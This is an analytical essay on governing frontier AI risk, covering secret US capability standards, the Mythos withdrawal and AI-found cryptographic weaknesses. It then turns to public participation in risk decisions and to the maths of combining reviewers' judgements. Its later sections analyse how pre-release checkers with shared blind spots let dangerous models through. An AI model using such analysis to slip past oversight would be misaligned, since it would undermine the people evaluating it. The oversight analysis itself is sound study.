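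Governments have a reasonable case for classifying a test of hacking ability, since a detailed account could teach attackers something and developers could train their models to pass the test. But secrecy also removes most ways of discovering that the test is poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Researchers could find the railway's scour threshold too lenient only because they knew what it was, whereas nobody outside a small group can check the NSA's standard.

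### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models by other means. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because a public service cannot easily check each user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and the models returned the next day.

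The standard behind the decision was unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing, applied after the fact and with no evident logic. Regulators sometimes have to act before tests are complete. Aviation authorities, for example, can ground an aircraft on suspicion, but they work under published rules and have to explain what would let it fly again.

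The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this approach fits AI models badly, because a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the responsible bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as an export. A specific control on models' underlying data files would have fitted better, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that created one.

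Anthropic had also been in a long dispute with the administration over limits on the military use of its models, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Some commentators therefore suspect that officials wanted to punish the company, but the available evidence is not enough to confirm or rule this out. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test, because outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic's models exceeded it and whether a competitor's did too.

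### Whether the American system amounts to licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. He thinks no company could ignore a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

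The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but others share its conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order an involuntary approval regime in practice. A White House official denied this, saying that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

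The denial is hard to reconcile with later reporting. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It doesn't name the models or explain the decisions, so readers can't check whether the officials were right. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a leader of the administration's AI task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company can still legally refuse a request, but it has good reason to expect trouble if it does.

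Licensing may be a sensible way to handle dangerous models. A formal licence would have some advantages over the present system, because an applicant would know the test, receive reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists basic matters that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

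The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about how officials might use such a power. People use AI models to write and argue, and an administration could cite security to punish a company for a model it considered too "woke". Secrecy increases this danger, since a company that gave in might never say so. Secrecy also limits what the NSA's technical skill can contribute. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly. That is a strong reason to let it supply evidence, but not to let it decide in secret how much risk is acceptable.

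### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that places most of the checking inside the companies. It has four layers: a company's internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The plan resembles the four jobs in the European Code, and it gives directors a clear duty to find out what their engineers know. Such a committee might have asked Anthropic why a gap in its classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

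The accord does not set penalties, define the standards auditors should apply or specify who chooses the auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire a firm that wants its other business, and without common standards, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Cato Institute also complains that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep such commitments, and that nothing defines when a company has failed to keep them. The government called for these layers of oversight but took on none of them itself. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office can ask to see the findings of a company's own checkers.

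Two months later, some of the companies asked for more. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged Congress to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) interpret such appeals as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making.

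A less dramatic explanation for the appeal is competition. Amodei had just delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, which he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay hurts each company less if its competitors must also wait. Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its promise to pause alone. The appeal is self-interested to that extent, but it also calls for something only a government can do, because a careful company cannot make its competitors wait.

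The Trump administration has not accepted the idea. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on "super intelligence", which has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government. Trump favours light regulation and has argued that strict oversight would help China, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

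### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Companies and the government had been judging the risk together for months before the public learned of it. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers.

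The companies had reported the findings to the government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei writes that in the summer the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption, he writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, and Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

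The NSA also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research and to confine it to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the companies' joint statement to mean that tests were continuing. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause.

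They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, though she also favoured careful disclosure. People trust a code because experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it, so stopping legitimate researchers from trying leaves everyone relying on codes that an enemy may already have broken. The argument is persuasive if the main danger is that China or a criminal group will find the same weaknesses independently. It is less persuasive if the danger is that China could steal the American work, a fear VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, because a pause would leave less to steal. The NSA's proposal for small teams may address both concerns, provided the teams keep working and the people who need to protect their systems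 learn the results.

The long silence is harder to judge. People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret until a fix is ready, but here the replacement standards already existed. An earlier general warning could have persuaded companies and hospitals to switch sooner, and delay put their data at risk even though nobody could yet read their messages. According to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Some companies moved quickly once they were told. For example, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. But a rival can learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find, and officials may have needed time to check the mathematics.

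The NSA had a conflict of interest in striking this balance, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and can benefit from a weakness that others do not know about. It warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the discovery to itself. But the people whose bank details and medical records were at risk could not weigh the delay against the danger, because they did not know there was a decision to make.

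## What the public knows and what it may decide

A hospital patient may want to know that her records depend on a weak code, but that does not show she should help decide when officials disclose the weakness. Writers on risk give three reasons for including people like her. People exposed to a risk may know things the experts do not. Their values should count, because deciding how much risk to accept depends partly on values. And they may have a right to refuse a danger that others create. If people have useful knowledge, an expert can interview them and still decide alone. If their values count, the expert must also weigh what they care about. If they have a right to refuse, the expert no longer makes the decision.

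### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto upland parts of Britain. Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, describes what followed, drawing on interviews with Lake District hill farmers. Scientists and ministers first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and scientists confidently expected the problem to pass in about three weeks. Farmers could tolerate a short ban, since very few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. Three weeks later the government extended the ban indefinitely. In Cumbria it soon reduced the restricted area from about 500 farms to 150, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne published his study six years later.

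The forecast came from research on alkaline clay, which binds caesium before plants can absorb it. A lamb on clay soil would take in the caesium once and then gradually lose it. The Lake District hills have acid peat, where caesium stays available to roots, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. Scientists took about two years to discover their mistake.

The farmers probably could not have corrected the error. Wynne credits them with knowing their land and animals, but not the chemistry of caesium. Some ecologists told him that they had understood the problem and that the government had ignored their warnings.

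Local knowledge would have helped in other ways. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on several hillside plots and fenced sheep in to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have little of this grass, and one farmer said the lambs would strip it within days.

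These mistakes cost the farmers money. Contaminated sheep had to carry a mark and sold for very low prices, while lowland buyers made large profits once the animals recovered. Some farmers followed the scientists' advice to wait and then lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

Many farmers also suspected that much of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby. Scientists replied that the mixture of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so older material contains proportionally less of it. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while the ratio for a typical Sellafield sample was about ten to one. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site.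 The farmers had been partly right, though some of their evidence proved little by itself, such as one farmer's observation that steam from the plant's cooling towers met the hills just where the contamination was worst.

The farmers were better placed to judge how officials took measurements. One farmer watched an inspector check sheep with a radiation counter. When 13 or 14 failed, the inspector retested those and got the number down to three. If a borderline sheep has an even chance of failing any single test, half of such sheep will fail the first test but only a quarter will fail both. Retesting only the sheep that failed therefore favoured passing doubtful ones. This was a value choice that the inspector may have made without noticing, and only someone handling the sheep was in a position to see it.

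In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the Cumbrian case to argue for a limit on public participation. They regard the farmers as experts without certificates, and consider "lay expertise" a contradiction in terms. The farmers' years of keeping sheep entitled them to be heard on grazing but not on reactor design, and a Londoner without that experience had no comparable claim. Collins and Evans would let the wider public take part in the political side of a decision and leave the technical side to people with relevant knowledge, certified or not.

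Wynne's evidence fits this fairly well, since he too describes the farmers as specialists. The farmers may also be an unusually favourable example. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book modelled on his study, says that the local people in the book had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The argument from knowledge therefore supports seeking out people with particular experience more than asking everyone.

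But somebody has to recognise that experience, and in Cumbria the official experts did not. Wynne also objected that Collins and Evans take for granted what the technical question is. If officials ask only how quickly caesium leaves a lamb, a farmer who knows that the valley grass will run out seems to have nothing relevant to add.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, wanted to do research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about whether a dangerous new organism might escape. People also disagreed about whether the public had any right to a voice, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. After two hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the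 two highest containment levels, P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research* reports. The council later extended it by three months.

The council also asked James Sullivan, the city manager, to set up a review board. He chose residents "from different walks of life" and explained why in the City of Cambridge's letter of 6 August 1976. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. He also decided against a board of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and most of them already had a settled opinion. The members he chose included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. None of the members did scientific research,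 but the board knew more about disease than nine residents picked at random would have.

The board had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, with Sullivan's approval, and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. Sullivan gave the members two months, but they took about four. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides.

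In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, with extra local conditions. According to a newspaper report from the time, *One city's concern*, its members had concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits. Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted a complete ban, but when his amendment failed, he joined the other councillors in approving the board's proposals (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

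The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, passed 9–0 on 7 February 1977, banned experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with specially weakened organisms. Laboratories had to train their staff, write a safety manual, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any were surviving in workers' intestines. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member approved by the city's health board. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

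The case is good evidence for the argument from values. The board decided which precautions would make the uncertainty about the biology tolerable. It could not resolve that uncertainty and did not claim to. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson. Cambridge Day is slightly less flattering, noting that the research's supporters had the more polished presentation as well as the existing data. Lay boards and committees of managers can both mistake polish for evidence.

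Whether Cambridge consented to the risk is harder to say. Individual consent, of the kind a surgeon needs, is hopeless for a danger that a whole city shares. Suppose each of roughly 100,000 residents had a 99.99 per cent chance of agreeing to the research, independently of the others. The chance that nobody would refuse is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If everyone had a veto, almost nothing risky could go ahead, including things that nearly everyone wanted.

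The city offered a collective substitute. Residents could speak at hearings, people from the city examined the evidence, and councillors whom residents could vote out made the decision and could later change it. In 1981 the city moved from reviewing individual experiments to issuing permits, according to Cambridge Day. The *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2022) still forbids work that needs the highest level of containment. Residents who lost the argument in 1977 had at least had a fair chance to win it, but people in Boston and Somerville had not, even though an escaped organism could have spread there too.

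### Analysis and deliberation

Two decades after Cambridge improvised its procedure, the US National Research Council proposed a general one in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Its committee had set out to study how to make finished risk assessments usable by officials and the public. It concluded that this comes too late, because the scientists may have studied the wrong question. They have to choose "the right science" as well as do it correctly.

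Under the Council's approach, officials, scientists and the people affected first discuss what decision they face and what harms they care about. Analysts then study those harms, and everyone discusses the results. If the discussion raises new questions, the analysts study those too. The Council calls this an "analytic-deliberative process" and expects discussion to improve the factual findings as well as the decision. Scientists already improve their findings through discussion when they review one another's papers.

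The dispute over a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, shows what an ordinary assessment can miss. The authorities planned test burns to reduce uncertainty about the danger, but the burns only made the controversy worse. Some neighbours worried that, by the time of the burns, the owners would have spent so much on the plant that the government could not refuse it whatever the tests found. A more accurate emissions figure did not address that worry. Others asked whether an incinerator would encourage companies to produce more waste.

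The Council makes a similar criticism of the research on dioxin. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment that concentrated on how much cancer different doses of dioxin cause. A town deciding on an incinerator has to consider many other chemicals, and it may care just as much about whether it already has more than its share of polluting plants. Full agreement among the pathologists about the tumours would have given the town only part of what it needed to decide.

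The procedure takes time and money, and the Council recommends extensive discussion for only a small number of important and contentious decisions. There is also little evidence that the procedure works. In a later chapter, the National Academies concede that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples or clearly defined success.

From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, regularly held consensus conferences, where lay people deliberated on subjects such as genetic engineering and food irradiation. A typical panel of about 14 people spent two weekends learning about the subject, wrote the questions they wanted answered and helped to choose the experts. At a public conference lasting three or four days, they questioned the experts and then wrote a report by themselves. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions. Parliament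 was free to ignore these reports, though after the first conference it declined to fund the genetic engineering of animals in a national research programme.

This design lets lay people control the questions, which neither the Cumbrian farmers nor the residents of East Liverpool could do. Its main weakness is that the panels are small. If 1 person in 20 belongs to a group with a special reason to worry, such as people living beside chemical plants, a randomly chosen panel of 14 has a 49 per cent chance of including none of them. For a panel of 40, the chance is 13 per cent.

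### Whether the public misjudges risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that governments should follow public fears. In *Probability Neglect* (2002) he argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He relies partly on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who found that probability had much less effect on what people would pay to avoid an outcome when that outcome frightened them. The median amount people would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 for a 1 per cent chance of the loss and $18 for a 99 per cent chance.

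Sunstein concludes that a government that responds to such fears will spend heavily on vivid dangers and neglect duller ones that kill more people. He wants expert agencies to compare costs and benefits, and to respect the public's values but not its factual mistakes.

The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's colleagues, replies that many apparent mistakes are really differences in values. In studies from the same period as Fischhoff's 1978 survey, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet both lay groups estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, while the lay ratings also reflected dread, lack of control, unfairness and the possibility of catastrophe.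 Slovic considers these legitimate concerns that expert assessments tend to leave out.

Slovic is clearly right about some of these. Whether the people who bear a risk also receive the benefit is a question of fairness, and a toxicologist has no special authority on it. He is less clearly right about dread. Many of his respondents thought a disastrous year for nuclear power would kill tens of thousands of people. It is hard to distinguish in a survey between someone who reasonably gives extra weight to a catastrophe on that scale, as the American nuclear regulator's advisers did, and someone who ignores how unlikely it is, as the people facing the shock did.

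Discussion can help to separate factual mistakes from values. If a person learns the probability, hears the other side and still objects, it is more reasonable to treat the objection as a value. But Sunstein has found that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk, so a panel needs members who disagree and somebody neutral to run it. Experts need correction too. After Chernobyl, scientists confidently promised Cumbrian farmers that restrictions on their sheep would last three weeks, but they had based their calculations on the wrong type of soil.

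### What polls on AI can establish

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults thought it was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The unease crosses party lines, though about three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

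A politician could fairly conclude that most voters want more control over AI, but she could not tell how much risk they would accept or which risks they had in mind. The Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of adults rated the risks to society as high. When Pew asked these people for their main reason, 27 per cent mentioned damage to human abilities and relationships, while 17 per cent mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI. These concerns call for very different policies, and only about one adult in ten (17 per cent of 57 per cent) both rated the risks as high and gave control as the main reason.

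People also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China does. When Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose caution. The two results need not conflict, but either one alone would mislead a government.

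Voters are even less certain about who should decide. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress. Verasight (2026) found that 81 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system, yet only 30 per cent said they trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model was safe. People may reasonably want the government to have this power even if they doubt its judgment. But in a poll they cannot explain their reasons, or reconsider their answers after hearing the drawbacks of a delay.

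### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, time to hear evidence and argue before they make recommendations. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes one that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire, including 177 from people willing to attend. They drew 40 participants from the volunteers by a lottery weighted to correct some of the bias among them. For example, 49 per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who replied and 38 per cent of the final group. The lottery could not correct for whatever made the volunteers, only 2.5 per cent of those invited, willing to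 give up two weekends.

The participants heard from experts and politicians on the first two days, chose five main issues on the third and wrote 20 proposals on the fourth. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force on cybercrime, labels for human work and a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. In the earlier questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the participants did not specify in any proposal which dangerous abilities a model should be allowed to have or what chance of a disaster would be too high.

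The organisers had some stake in the result. The EPFL AI Center ran the event, one of its professors gave the introductory lecture, and one proposal calls for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. On average, participants left with a more favourable view of AI. This may be because they learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. A sceptic would still want to see the result of an assembly organised by a consumer group or a trade union.

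In 2026 the European Commission held a larger panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states. They met for three sessions on the resilience of democracy, with AI as one of several topics, and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, and the Swiss organisers likewise describe their participants' proposals as material for future debate. Neither panel's proposals were binding, and neither panel has yet had an effect comparable with the Cambridge ordinance. The Cambridge board's advice was not binding either, but the council it advised had a moratorium in force and had to decide what to do when it ended.

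Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They compare the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player fears being the only one to do so. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang think outside evaluators could supply some of that confidence, but not if AI companies hire them and write the thresholds they use, because they want a witness that all sides find credible.

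The argument depends on China and the United States both preferring a shared slowdown to a lead. If either would rather be ahead, better assurance will not persuade it to slow down. Both would also have to believe that the assembly was fair, which may be no easier than believing each other.

A more limited role seems more practical. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes that an assembly decide in advance how much risk society should bear and what officials may do in an emergency, then review afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because they are faster and some of the details are dangerous to share. This is close to Collins and Evans's division between technical and political questions, and it has the same difficulty, because the specialists' choice of tests can settle much of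 the political question before the assembly meets.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

The Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans and the universities' safety reports, but citizens who want to judge an AI model's dangerous capabilities can see much less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, the American government keeps its own thresholds secret, and the companies that found weaknesses in encryption are withholding their methods. Developers have also hardly consulted the public about their thresholds.

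Some of this secrecy does little harm to public judgement. A citizen can decide that a 1 per cent yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high without learning how to make the pathogen. She needs to know the estimated chance, how unsure the testers are, who would be exposed and what people would lose if the company held the model back. A company could publish most of that without helping an attacker. Verasight found that 89 per cent of Americans want companies to disclose the results of all internal safety tests. Full disclosure would be unwise for tests involving weapons, but the same people might accept a summary if somebody explained why.

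However, a summary hides the testers' value choices. A statement that a model "does not provide meaningful help" to an attacker leaves out the pass mark, the number of attempts and how the testers scored a nearly correct answer. In Cumbria, a farmer discovered the repeated tests on failed sheep only because he was there. Citizens who cannot attend an AI evaluation need someone there who will answer their questions as well as the developer's.

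A small citizens' panel could see the sensitive evidence under an oath of secrecy, as jurors do in some criminal trials. Its members could ask why testers stopped after ten attempts and what happened after a hundred, and publish their verdict on the risk without the technical details. But everyone else would have to trust them, much as readers now have to trust METR, and 40 people chosen at random are more likely than six professionals to accidentally reveal something secret. Such panels would suit a few major decisions better than reviews of every new model.

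Secrecy can also make people disbelieve accurate information later. After the 1957 fire at Sellafield, farmers nearby had to pour away contaminated milk for weeks, and the authorities concealed much about the accident for decades. In the 1980s, the farmers asked for pre-Chernobyl measurements of caesium on the high ground. The agriculture ministry first sent data from after Chernobyl, then data from the coast. The farmers concluded that officials were either hiding the measurements or had never made any. When Wynne's team asked the farmers why they rejected the scientists' evidence about isotopes, many talked about the fire, and the researchers at first thought these farmers had not answered the question.

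## Combining many judgements into one

Once farmers, scientists, evaluators and officials have given their opinions about a risk, somebody has to combine them into one decision. The seven pathologists who re-read the dioxin slides in 1990 voted. Voting can make a group much more reliable than its individual members, but under some conditions adding members adds almost no reliability.

### When a majority beats its members

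In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the first "jury theorem". Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance p, greater than one half, of choosing correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

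With three reviewers, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that a majority of three is right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78 per cent. A majority of seven is right 87 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 92 per cent. But if each reviewer is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 25 per cent.

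It is often hard to tell whether a reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who forecasts rain every day soon has a record that others can check, but reviewers who judge whether an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe have no such record.

Independence is even harder to secure. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the members' independence and their competence are in fundamental tension. In risk assessment, experts become competent by learning the same methods and studying the same evidence, so a flaw in either can mislead all of them.

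### Errors that reviewers share

Suppose that in 20 per cent of cases the evidence leads every reviewer to the wrong answer, and that in the other cases each reviewer is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But a majority of eleven is right about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the 92 per cent expected if their errors were independent, and adding reviewers cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent. After Chernobyl, a larger committee of scientists who all relied on research about clay soils would still have told the Cumbrian farmers to wait three weeks.

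A similar limit applies when reviewers estimate a quantity and somebody averages their answers. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, which happens less if they tend to err in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the equivalent number of independent reviewers is

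n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means the reviewers' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they all make the same error. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no panel with that correlation is worth more than two, however large it is.

Nobody has measured ρ for the people who review AI models, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. These reviewers often read documents that the same company chose for them, and many learned their methods from one another. A company that already has several such reviewers would probably gain more from adding one who gathers her own evidence than from adding several more who read the same documents.

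### Rules for stopping a release

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake alike, which may not be what a group wants when one of them could kill people. Suppose three independent checkers examine every AI model before release. Each misses a real danger 10 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 5 per cent of the time. The number of objections needed to stop a release makes a large difference:

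| Objections needed | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three | 27% | 0.01% |

If one objection is enough to stop a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all three checkers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance of stopping a safe model is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, because a single false alarm is enough. Requiring two objections makes both kinds of error less likely than relying on a single checker does.

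The choice between requiring one objection and requiring two depends on how bad each error is and how common dangerous models are. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, requiring only one objection prevents 0.05 × 0.027 misses for each model examined and adds 0.95 × 0.135 false alarms. It is worth doing if a miss is more than about 95 times as bad as a false alarm.

These figures again assume independence. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous models have a danger that none of the three can detect, perhaps because they all use the same test. Even if one objection is enough, the proportion of dangerous models that get through is then

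0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent, some fifty times more than before. A fourth checker with the same blind spot leaves it at 5 per cent. A fourth who misses one danger in ten but does not share the blind spot cuts it to about 0.5 per cent. On the 737 MAX, more FAA engineers reading Boeing's old safety assessment would not have discovered that MCAS had become stronger.

### When any one actor can go ahead

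In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, where they became the country's most hated pest. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their restraint made no difference once he acted. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any member of a group can act alone.

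In their model, each of N people estimates the value of a project to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful project is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of making this mistake, but the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent among four people. Among twelve, the number of AI developers whose safety policies Stelling and colleagues compared, it is 87 per cent. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

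AI developers also have a commercial reason to release models, which makes the problem worse. If one of them publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the caution of the other eleven does not protect people from it.

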